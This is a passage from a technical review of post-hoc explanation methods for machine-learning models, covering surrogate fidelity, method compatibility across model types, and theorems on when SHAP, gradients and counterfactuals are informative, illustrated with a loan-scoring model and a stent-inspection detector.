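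But unlike an ordinary surrogate, this weighted sum cannot predict the score of an applicant with different savings, because its inputs record only whether each of Alice's entries is present. Its match with Alice's own score is not evidence of quality either, because the method enforces it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that SHAP gives information about a model's behaviour on other inputs only if the model is simple enough. A bank could report the size of the sum's errors on subsets that contain some but not all of Alice's entries, such as the 15-point error here. Large errors mean that the features interact and that the attributions are a poor guide to what would happen if one feature changed.

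### Global surrogates and fidelity

A global surrogate is a separate model. To build one, the bank records the loan model's decisions on a large set of applications and trains a small decision tree on those decisions instead of on who repaid. Using a model's predictions as labels can improve fidelity substantially, according to *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020). The surrogate can also be a rule list, in which the first if-then statement that applies determines the output, or a sum of curves, with one curve per feature.

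The bank can also invent applications and run the model on them. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) uses this approach to grow decision trees and finds that it greatly reduces overfitting in larger trees. Its theory also predicts that the extracted trees will vary less as the number of samples grows.

Fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) makes this explicit by defining disagreement between a surrogate $g$ and a model $f$ as

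$$D_\mu(g,f)=\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}\big[(g(X)-f(X))^2\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the stated distribution of test inputs, which need not be the one used to build the surrogate. A fidelity figure without $\mu$ is hard to interpret.

Rare outcomes can make a fidelity score meaningless. Suppose the inspection network rejects 20 of 1,000 stents. A surrogate that always predicts "pass" matches the network on 980 of them, a fidelity of 98%, but explains none of the rejections. A surrogate that reproduces 18 of the 20 rejections but wrongly rejects 25 good stents has a lower fidelity, 97.3%, although it is far more useful to an engineer trying to understand the rejections. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists a simple remedy, calculating fidelity separately for each class. The surrogate that always predicts "pass" then scores 100% on passes and 0% on rejections.

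Average fidelity can also hide disagreements between the surrogate and the model near the decision boundary. *AtomEx* (2026) built surrogates with 99% fidelity to an image classifier. Its surrogate for "beagle" wrongly accepted 41 images that the classifier had rejected, and 34 of them came from a closely related class. The 99% therefore described how well the surrogate separated beagles from mostly unrelated images. A stent manufacturer faces the same risk if its test set contains many spotless stents and few with harmless reflections that resemble scratches.

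Fidelity can also differ between groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found gaps of up to 13.5% for global surrogates, and gaps remained even when the complex model was trained on equal numbers from each group. A bank could therefore report high average fidelity while giving one group of applicants noticeably worse explanations.

Opinions differ on how much fidelity is enough. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) considers decision trees with an average fidelity of 89% trustworthy in most cases. It argues that a perfect match is undesirable, because a network that a small tree can copy exactly gains nothing from its complexity. That argument is reasonable for designing networks, but 89% would be a poor acceptance criterion for the stent surrogate, since the 11% of disagreements could include every rejection. *Faithful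 to What?* (2025) adds that the behavior a surrogate fails to reproduce may be what makes a network valuable. In several of its tests, a linear surrogate closely matched a network but predicted the real outcomes less well than the network did, and sometimes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### Matching outputs for different reasons

A surrogate that agrees with the model on every test case may still reach its answers differently, just as two trees can give the same answers when one splits on savings and the other on the current account. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, agreement on outputs, from internal fidelity, agreement on how the decision is reached. One way to measure internal fidelity is to compare how the surrogate and the model rank the features by importance. For a complex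 model, though, that ranking often comes from SHAP or a similar method, so the check relies on another explanation that itself needs validating.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested whether open language models can stand in for closed ones, and found that models that agreed on predictions did not necessarily agree on which parts of the input mattered. Günther and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's 2019 call to stop using post-hoc explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong".

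Defenders of surrogate models reply that this is too much to expect of an approximation. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that an explanation is meaningful if it matches the model's behaviour near the decision being explained. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose giving people SHAP values together with evidence of how stable the values are and a plain statement of what people can conclude from them.

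The reply works for claims about behaviour. If a bank says that its tree predicts the loan model's decisions for a stated group of applicants, with a stated error rate for refusals, fidelity on a suitable test set is the right evidence. If the bank tells Alice that the model refused her because of her savings, it is making a claim about the reasons for the decision, which fidelity cannot establish. The bank could avoid this problem by replacing the model with the tree, because the tree's rules would then be the actual reasons for the decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* mentions this option for surrogates that perform comparably well.

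## Which models support which explanation methods

Whether an explanation method can run depends on the model. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients need a score that changes gradually with the input. Grad-CAM also needs an internal grid whose cells correspond to places in the photograph, and LRP needs a propagation rule for every layer. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP need only repeated queries to the model. In the table, "yes" means that the method runs, not that its output is faithful.

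| Method | Convolutional network | Plain vision transformer | Tree ensemble | Detector with stored examples | Model behind an interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Yes | Yes, often noisier | No, gradients are zero | Usually | No |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | After arranging patches in a grid | No | Only if it uses network features | No |
| Attention rollout | No | Yes | No | No | No |
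| LRP | Yes | With extra rules for attention | No | After rewriting it as a network | No |
| TreeSHAP | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Occlusion, RISE, LIME, KernelSHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes, by altering entries | Yes | Yes, at a cost |

### Tree ensembles and other steps without gradients

A decision tree's output changes only at its splits, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Suppose a tree adds 60 points of risk for savings below €2,000. An applicant with €1,500 would get the same score with €1,501. Günther and colleagues point out that a zero gradient only rules out a split at the applicant's exact values. SmoothGrad averages these zeros. Integrated gradients adds them up along the path from the baseline to the applicant, so the software returns 0 even if the baseline's score and the applicant's differ by 60. A completeness check would expose that error.

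TreeSHAP computes SHAP values directly from the splits and leaves of a tree model. Lundberg and colleagues showed that its running time grows with $TLD^2$, for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, instead of exponentially. It can handle each tree separately because the SHAP values of a sum of models are the sums of the individual models' SHAP values.

Gradient-boosted trees, a common type of ensemble, also allow an exact comparison of two applicants. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) starts from the fact that the score is a sum of one value per tree,

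$$f(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\big(\ell_m(x)\big),$$

where $\ell_m(x)$ is the leaf that applicant $x$ reaches in tree $m$ and $v_m$ gives that leaf's value. If three trees give Alice 10, 20 and 5 points and give an accepted applicant 10, 5 and 5, the second tree accounts for the whole gap of 15. The calculation needs no surrogate and no baseline. Its result is in units of trees, though, so someone still has to translate "tree 2" into savings or account entries, which gets harder when hundreds of trees differ.

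Combining models can make exact explanation much harder. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, interpreting an ensemble is intractable in general, even if every member is small. Ensembles of a few decision trees are an exception, but the problem remains intractable for ensembles of a few linear models, although each linear model is easy to read by itself. The results still allow fast methods for particular quantities, such as the Shapley values that TreeSHAP computes. If an ensemble averages the scores of several networks, its gradient is the average of theirs, but if the networks vote, the gradient is zero.

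Other steps outside a network also block gradients. Loan software may sort savings into bands before the network receives them, and inspection software turns the final score into pass or fail. Engineers usually explain how the network's input affects the score, instead of how the raw data affects the verdict. The explanation then omits the steps before and after the network, which can matter. In the study by Kauffmann and colleagues, a change in how the software shrank the photographs made a detector miss far more defects. A provider should therefore state which part of the software its heatmap covers, or apply a query method to the whole system.

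### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from other tokens, and attention weights set how much it takes from each. The basic version adds a class token, which collects information from the patches for the final classification.

Attention weights are not attributions, even though they can be displayed as a heatmap, because a patch's effect depends on both its weight and the value it supplies. For example, a patch on a clamp with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a patch on a scratch with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2 contributes 0.4.

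Researchers first argued about this for text models. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words in recurrent models, which read text word by word, and more strongly in simpler models. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the same study could replace the learned weights with completely different ones without changing the output. A reply titled "Attention is not not Explanation" objected that the replacements did not perform as reliably as the learned weights. This objection weakens the claim that attention can never explain a prediction, but it gives no reason to treat a weight as a measure of an input's contribution.

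Attention rollout combines the weights of all layers. If $A_\ell$ is the table of attention weights in layer $\ell$ and $I$ the identity matrix, which represents the information that each token carries over unchanged, then

$$R_\ell=\tfrac12\,(A_\ell+I)\,R_{\ell-1},\qquad R_0=I.$$

The heatmap is the class token's row in the last $R$, laid out as a grid. Jia and colleagues note that rollout ignores which class the user asks about, so for a network that distinguishes scratches from dents, rollout produces the same map for both. To correct this, some variants in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* weight the attention by the gradient of the chosen class's score.

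Grad-CAM can run on a plain transformer once the software arranges the patch tokens in a grid, but it doesn't work at every layer. The classifier uses only the final class token, so the final patch tokens don't affect the score and their gradient is zero. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues therefore used the tokens at the start of the last block in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026).

Many newer transformers have a different structure. Swin, for example, restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches from stage to stage. It ends in a coarse grid and has no class token, so it suits Grad-CAM but cannot support rollout. Jia and colleagues conclude that compatibility depends on the form in which a model passes on its information, not on whether it is a transformer.

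*Does Explainability Transfer?* tested 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers. Two of the methods, rollout and AttnLRP (a version of LRP with rules for attention), were defined for only one of the transformers. The comparison measured how often a map's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object, which a random point does about 61% of the time. Grad-CAM's brightest pixel fell inside the box 98% of the time on the convolutional network, but only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation. The methods ranked differently on different networks, with an average correlation of 0.35 between pairs of rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. The test compares maps with objects, so it does not measure faithfulness. Still, a manufacturer that replaces its network has good reason to choose and test the explanation method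 again.

Two papers by nearly the same authors explain Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT differently. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, attribute it to the lack of a final spatial grid. *Does Explainability Transfer?* found a 7-by-7 grid, but with activity spread much more evenly across it than in Swin. The second account is more convincing because it rests on a measurement. It also means a provider cannot establish compatibility just by confirming that a grid exists.

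*HiLRP* extends LRP to these newer networks by reducing their operations to four types (weighted sums, products of two internal values, normalisation and rearrangement) and giving each type its own rule. A missing rule is dangerous because the failure is hard to see. Without their rule, some normalisation layers force the attributions to add up to zero, yet the map still has a bright spot in a sensible place. The software therefore stops if such a layer runs without its rule. A provider could also compare the sum of the attributions with the model's score, although even *HiLRP*'s default rule for attention kept only 0.82 of the total in one test, against 0.29 for AttnLRP's.

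When a network supports several methods, they may disagree. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) compared Grad-CAM and rollout on a part-convolutional, part-transformer network that outlines foot ulcers. Grad-CAM's maps were mostly closer to the wounds, but rollout did slightly better in a test that removed and restored highlighted pixels. Rollout isn't a safe default either, since it scored lowest of four transformer methods in the patch-removal tests that *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) ran on ImageNet, a standard photo dataset.

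### Detectors with stored examples or many outputs

Because defects are rare, some inspection systems learn only from flawless products. PatchCore, from *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), runs photographs of flawless products through an existing network and stores the features of small patches. It scores each patch of a new photograph by its distance from similar stored patches, and flags the product if at least one patch is anomalous. The version in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) compares 784 patches per photograph with a bank of stored features, reduced from about 200,000 entries.

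The detector bases its decision on the same patch scores that form the heatmap, so the heatmap is not a post-hoc explanation. The manufacturer can truthfully say that the reddest patch decided the outcome, but not what was unusual about that patch, because the distance is measured between network features that nobody has named. Kauffmann and colleagues found that PatchCore, too, lost performance when the resizing routine changed. An engineer can at least inspect the closest stored patches, and the method in the 2026 paper lets people correct the patch bank without retraining the network.

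For simpler anomaly detectors that measure distances, researchers can write an equivalent neural network and apply layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to it. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* calls this "neuralization" and describes networks that extract features, compute distances and pool them into a score. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) extended the method to a broader family of detectors. Rewriting a detector this way leaves its score unchanged, but the saliency map still depends on which LRP rules researchers choose.

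In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) look for a different kind of explanation, the smallest set of features that guarantees the classification. Finding this set is computationally hard for some types of feature and distance, but general-purpose solvers could do it in practice.

Object detectors return many boxes, each with a class and a confidence, and a heatmap has to explain one of them. *Explaining What Machines See* describes D-RISE, a version of RISE that weights each mask by how closely the detections in the masked image resemble the chosen one. The provider therefore has to decide what counts as resemblance, for example whether a box can be in the right place but have the wrong class. *PIEDet* (2026) mentions a gradient-based alternative, ODAM, which produces maps for both the class and the location of a single object.

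### Models behind an interface

A bank that sees only the outputs of a scoring company's model has to use query methods. In principle, these work with any model, but in practice the altered inputs must be meaningful, the outputs repeatable and the queries affordable.

Jia and colleagues found that RISE's performance varied greatly with the type of image. On wafer maps, zero already means background, so hiding a region by setting its pixels to zero produces a fairly ordinary input. When the researchers erased pixels from these maps in the order RISE ranked them, the networks' confidence averaged only 0.09 to 0.13 over the whole process, so the top-ranked pixels mattered a great deal. On photographs of manufactured goods, the average was 0.66 to 0.94, and Grad-CAM did better than RISE for three of the four networks. Finer masks did not help. The researchers did not try other fill colours, so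 it is unclear whether the black patches caused the weaker results on photographs.

Results are not repeatable if the model answers partly at random or the company updates it between queries. Suppose repeated scores for the same application vary by about 0.02. An effect of 0.01 from changing one entry would be too small to detect in a single run, and the bank would need to average about 100 runs per altered application to reduce the variation to 0.002. Averaging does not help if the company replaces the model halfway through, because the surrogate then imitates a mixture of two models. If the interface returns only "approved" or "refused", most small alterations leave the answer unchanged and give the surrogate little to fit.

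A method can be too expensive to use. In Jia and colleagues' study, RISE needed 4,000 model runs per image, while rollout needed one. A factory that inspects 10,000 stents a day would need 40 million runs to explain every result with RISE. At a tenth of a cent per run, each explanation would cost €4, so the factory might explain only the rejections.

### Large language and multimodal models

A language model outputs text, so the provider has to choose a quantity to explain, such as the probability of one sentence. The provider can measure directly how that probability changes when each source passage is deleted in turn, but this takes a separate run for every passage. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a surrogate, AT2, that uses attention weights to predict the effects of deletions. This is more defensible than reading the weights themselves as contributions, because the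 provider can check the predictions by actually deleting passages. However, AT2 ignores interactions between words, and it has to recompute the attention weights because fast attention software does not store them.

AT2 needs access to the model's internals, which commercial interfaces rarely offer. An open model used in place of a commercial one may rely on different parts of the input.

Multimodal models such as CLIP, which matches images with texts, often return a similarity score for two inputs. Kauffmann and colleagues explained such scores with BiLRP, which assigns the similarity to pairs of features, one from each input. CLIP rated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the lower left corner. When they inserted a logo into every test picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. This drop is much stronger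 evidence for the explanation than the picture of the linked logos.

### Building the explanation into the model

The alternative is to use a model whose own steps people can follow. Zanon Diaz and colleagues recommend developing such models for inspection. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for them in 2019, arguing that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because a simple explanation that always matched the model could replace the model. A partly faithful explanation is a poor substitute in high-stakes decisions, since the person affected cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case. Rudin also disputed the assumption that complex models are generally more accurate, particularly on tables of meaningful entries such as loan applications.

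An additive model, which sums one curve per entry, is a natural candidate for the loan because "25 points for savings, 35 for the current account" is then the actual calculation. For such a model, SHAP values are the exact contributions measured against the average. But Günther and colleagues prove that if the curves may have arbitrarily many steps, one applicant's SHAP values do not narrow down how the model treats others. The bank would therefore also have to show Alice the savings curve before she could work out how much more to save.

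Additive models are poorly suited to photographs because the meaning of a pixel depends on its neighbours. A concept bottleneck network instead predicts named properties, such as "scratch" and "glare", and computes the verdict from them. An inspector can correct a property and see whether the verdict changes, but the manufacturer needs training images with labels for each property. The built-in explanation can be unfaithful. If the "scratch" score rises slightly whenever the clamp is visible, the clamp affects the verdict, but its effect appears in the explanation as evidence of a scratch.

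Prototype networks compare parts of an image with learned examples. *PIEDet* builds prototypes into an object detector, arguing that post-hoc maps come from a separate procedure and generally don't show what concept a highlighted region represents. Prototypes tie the explanation to the decision, but the network compares internal features, as PatchCore does, so an inspector may see two similar scratches when the network has matched two similar reflections.

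B-cos networks compute an image's score as a weighted sum of its pixel values, $S(x)=\sum_i W_i(x)\,x_i$, so the terms break the score down exactly. But the weights $W_i(x)$ change with the image, so the breakdown does not predict the score after someone edits the image, for example by retouching a scratch.

Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that these let a provider keep its most accurate model. Choosing a model for its explanations can indeed reduce accuracy. On the wafer maps, the plain transformer with rollout did best in Jia and colleagues' main erasure test, which tested each network with its own explanation method. But its accuracy, averaged equally over the classes, was 80%, compared with 90% for the convolutional networks. That result comes from small networks without pretraining and is weak evidence about additive or prototype models. *HiLRP* makes the more practical objection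 that building in an explanation means retraining, whereas post-hoc methods can explain the released models that people already use. A medical manufacturer would also have to revalidate the retrained network. Any loss of accuracy is easier to measure for the loan model, because the bank can train an additive model on the same applications and count how many more defaults it fails to predict.

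## Mathematical results on what explanations can show

An explanation method's output may support no conclusion about how the model behaves on other inputs, even if the method suits the model and runs without error. Theorems published since 2022 show this for SHAP, integrated gradients and plain gradients when the model could be arbitrarily complex. Some also identify extra facts about the model that would make such conclusions possible.

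### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients with axioms because they distrusted experiments. If erasing a map's top pixels barely lowers the score, the cause may be the map, the network, or an altered photograph unlike anything in the training data. They found no test that could separate these causes, so they asked which properties an attribution method should have:

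- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output, whatever the input, gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores.
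- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two features that the model treats interchangeably, and that have equal values, get equal attributions.

The plain gradient lacks sensitivity, as in the example of the scratch of depth 2. Among methods that add up gradients along a single route from baseline to input, only integrated gradients has all six properties. But *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) notes that averages over several routes can also preserve symmetry. Sarpong and Commey add that each of these uniqueness proofs covers only a class of methods chosen in advance. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual axioms lead to similar attributions, so agreement between methods is not strong evidence that they are right.

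None of the axioms concerns how changing a feature would affect the score. Suppose two loan models use only savings, and the bank compares Alice with two background applicants.

| Applicant | Savings | Risk score, model A | Risk score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background 1 | €0 | 60 | 20 |
| Alice | €2,500 | 50 | 50 |
| Background 2 | €5,000 | 20 | 60 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal Alice's score minus the background average, which is 50 − 40 = 10 for both models. She would probably conclude that her savings are too low. She would be right under model A, but under model B saving more would raise her risk score. The attribution of 10 does not rule out model B, though the bank could do so by requiring during training that more savings never increase the risk. The two loan models that both gave Alice attributions of 25 and 35 pose the same problem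 with two features.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues turned this problem into a general definition in work first posted in August 2025 and revised in November 2026. It starts from a set $\mathcal F$ of functions that the model might be, given what the reader already knows, such as all decision trees. The reader then learns the score $f(x_0)$ for one input $x_0$ and receives an explanation $\mathcal E(f,x_0)$. Each step can shrink the set:

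$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}.$$

It is not enough for the second set to be smaller, because an explanation can exclude a few functions without saying anything useful about other applicants, as a tree's zero gradient does. Günther and colleagues therefore draw a random sample $S$ of other inputs and look only at the scores that each function gives to them. An explanation is informative if, for some sample size,

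$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\big)>0,$$

where $|_S$ restricts the functions to the sample. With an uninformative explanation, every combination of scores that was possible for, say, 1,000 other applicants remains possible afterwards. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful and uninformative. For a model known to be a weighted sum, by contrast, the gradient and one score determine the whole function.

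The theorems cover four kinds of explanation, including anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "savings below €1,000 and account overdrawn". Its precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision. A counterfactual is a changed input that gets the opposite decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is | Informative if the reader knows that the model is |
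|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope, or a polynomial | a function with limits on slope and curvature, or a polynomial with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP (marginal) | a tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision between 0 and 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
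| Anchor, precision 100% | none of the classes studied | a tree of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or a continuous or differentiable function | a tree of limited depth, or a function with limited slope if the reader also gets the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | none of the classes studied | a tree of any depth, or a continuous or differentiable function |

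The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as the rules do not overlap). A consumer group that pooled thousands of refusal letters still could not rule out with certainty any pattern of decisions on new applicants.

### A proof and a steep gradient

The proof for gradients starts with any differentiable function $g$ that matches the model's score at $x_0$, and a random sample of other inputs. With probability 1, none of these inputs is $x_0$, so some small ball around $x_0$ contains none of them. We can modify $g$ inside that ball so that its gradient at $x_0$ equals the reported one, without changing its value at $x_0$ or anywhere outside the ball. The modified function fits both the prediction and the explanation, and it gives every input in the sample the same score as $g$. The reported gradient therefore doesn't rule out any scores on the sample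 that the prediction alone allowed.

A single formula shows how badly a gradient can mislead:

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(10{,}000x),\qquad f'(x)=1+100\cos(10{,}000x).$$

The function stays within 0.01 of $x$, so its graph looks like a straight line. But its gradient ranges from −99 to 101, and is negative at just under half of all points. At a point where the gradient is −99, increasing $x$ by 0.1 raises the score by between 0.08 and 0.12, whereas a reader going by the gradient would expect it to fall by 9.9.

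SmoothGrad would help in principle, because the average gradient under noise of standard deviation 0.001 is almost exactly 1. But with the usual 50 noisy copies, the random error would be about 10, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 500,000 copies. Running the model at two points 0.1 apart takes much less computation and gives a slope between 0.8 and 1.2.

A limit on curvature rules out such ripples. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then

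$$\big|f(x)-f(x_0)-f'(x_0)(x-x_0)\big|\le\frac{\beta}{2}(x-x_0)^2.$$

With a gradient of 1 and $\beta=2$, a step of 0.1 must raise the score by between 0.09 and 0.11. The rippled function also has a limit, $\beta=1{,}000{,}000$, but for the same step it only guarantees that the gradient's prediction is off by less than 5,000. Gradients count as informative in both cases because an explanation meets the definition if it rules out anything at all. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future research. A provider that relies on the positive theorems would therefore need to report the value of $\beta$.

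Limited tree depth has the same weakness. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, and the proof for SHAP uses a sample of about that size, or 8 applicants at depth 3 but about a million at depth 20. An ensemble that adds 1,000 trees of depth 6 can be rewritten as one tree, but that tree may be 6,000 levels deep, so the depth limit is far too loose to help Alice.

For deep trees, SHAP fails because Alice's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the model's scores for inputs that share at least one exact entry with hers. A deep tree can give everyone else any scores without changing her values, as long as the average stays the same. This argument assumes continuous features, so that two people almost never share a value. The theorem does not directly cover categorical features, which are common on loan forms and can have the same value for thousands of applicants.

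### Attributions that do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, treat the reader's inference as a statistical test. The reader wants to decide between two claims, such as "more savings would lower the score" and "more savings would raise it", using only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. For every method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients, they prove that

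$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin reaches this limit without using any information about the model. Models A and B show why the limit holds. Both produce an attribution of 10, so any rule based on that number must treat them alike, and if it is right about one, it is wrong about the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours a reader might want to distinguish, provided that the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

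For small enough changes to the input, the plain gradient correctly identifies whether the score is sensitive to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy more axioms but can fail at this because they also depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline.

The least favourable model may never occur. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this objection by averaging over the functions $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

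They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the tests of whether a feature mattered and in which direction to change it. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image result is weak evidence about heatmaps in a stent factory, because the tests covered single pixels and an inspector wants to know about a scratch or a clamp.

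Their alternative is to query the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, they vary it at random $n$ times and watch for a change of at least $\varepsilon$ in the output. If the feature moves within a range $\delta$ and the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, the test never flags a feature without effect, and it detects one that matters with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

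For a 1% change in output, a 5% range and $L=1$, five runs give a probability of 92%. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. A provider that owns the model may still be able to afford this, but a bank that pays for every query would have to choose carefully what to test.

### SHAP and logical relevance

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares SHAP with a stricter notion of importance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed.

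One of their examples can be restated as a loan rule. A model approves existing customers who have savings and new customers who have a guarantor. Alice is an existing customer with a guarantor but no savings, so the model refuses her. Being an existing customer without savings is enough to ensure refusal, so her guarantor is irrelevant. But if all eight combinations of answers are equally likely, her exact Shapley values are −0.25 for being an existing customer, −0.375 for having no savings and +0.125 for having a guarantor. The guarantor's value is not zero because having one matters for new customers.

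Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes/no functions of four features. For 99.67% of them, at least one input had an irrelevant feature with a non-zero Shapley value, and for 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on at least one input. These percentages make the problems look more common than they are, because each function has 16 inputs and is counted if a problem occurs on just one. Across all inputs to all the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one about 10% of the time. For models trained on six benchmark datasets, this share ranged from 3% to 59%.

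Defenders of SHAP can reply that it instead measures a feature's average effect when other features are unknown. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that earlier work justified Shapley values by claiming that a feature without influence gets a score of zero. But the dummy axiom requires a zero score only for features that never affect the model's output, and the guarantor does affect it for new customers. SHAP therefore satisfies the axiom while giving Alice a misleading account of her refusal, which could make the bank's explanation inadequate under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

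The problem affects models with numerical outputs as well as yes/no functions. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives examples that include smooth models and models whose output cannot change abruptly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a repair that keeps the Shapley formula but gives a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. Alice's status as an existing customer and her lack of savings would then each score 0.5, and the guarantor would score 0.

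In their experiments, the average agreement between the old and new rankings ranged from 0 to 0.84 across eleven datasets, where 1 means the top features match perfectly. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which fits the result for handwritten digits (0) but not the one for iris flowers (0.84). For complex models, their software checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so the guarantee covers only that sample.

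*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If savings and account balance rise and fall together, the bank's original and retrained models may be equally accurate but rely on the two features in opposite orders. The ranking must then change with the model, be wrong about one of the models, or leave the two features tied. A provider should therefore not treat every change in the ranking after retraining as an error in the explanation method.

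### What an outside auditor would need

Under the AI Act and the GDPR, someone outside a company may want to check its explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many random cases an auditor needs for this check if the auditor sees only the input, decision and explanation for each case. They define a local explanation as a region around the input together with a simple classifier meant to match the model there. LIME, gradients and anchors fit this definition, but SHAP does not, because it has no clear region or local classifier.

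To check Alice's explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who fall in her region. If the region covers a share $\lambda$ of all applicants, an average of one in every $1/\lambda$ applicants falls in it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, even if the auditor combines weak evidence from many regions.

The region an explanation covers can be extremely small. In one of their examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. With $d$ features, a linear explanation at a point on the outer sphere either errs on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a $3^{1-d}$ share of the data. For the loan model's 16 entries, that limit would be about one applicant in 14 million. The example is artificial, and real loan data may allow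 far larger regions, but few banks report the size of the regions their explanations cover.

An auditor who can submit new inputs can check an explanation much more easily. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see greater access to the model as the only way forward, but they don't specify what kind. If the bank discloses the region, the auditor can generate realistic applications inside it instead of waiting for customers to fall there. By the formula used for the stent inspection, 299 random cases without a mismatch would give 95% confidence that the simple classifier matches the model on at least 99% of the region. That number does not depend on the region's size. Passing this audit would show only that the outputs match, and a company could pass it with an explanation that misleads in some other way.

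### How far the theorems reach

Günther and colleagues study tables of numbers and leave images and text to future work. Their proof for gradients holds for any number of features, and so for any number of pixels, but it assumes data spread throughout the space of possible inputs. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the theorem may not apply to them. It is therefore unsafe to cite the theorems as proof that heatmaps of stents are uninformative.

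Real models may also be simpler than the theorems allow for. Training tends to favour some functions over others, and a bank is unlikely to use a model whose output rises and falls 10,000 times as savings increase. This is a good reason to expect many explanations to be roughly right, but the theorems still hold. Even if the bank's model is a straight line, its gradient is uninformative to a reader who knows only that the model is differentiable. To interpret the gradient, the reader also needs to know that the model is simple, which the bank must first have established.

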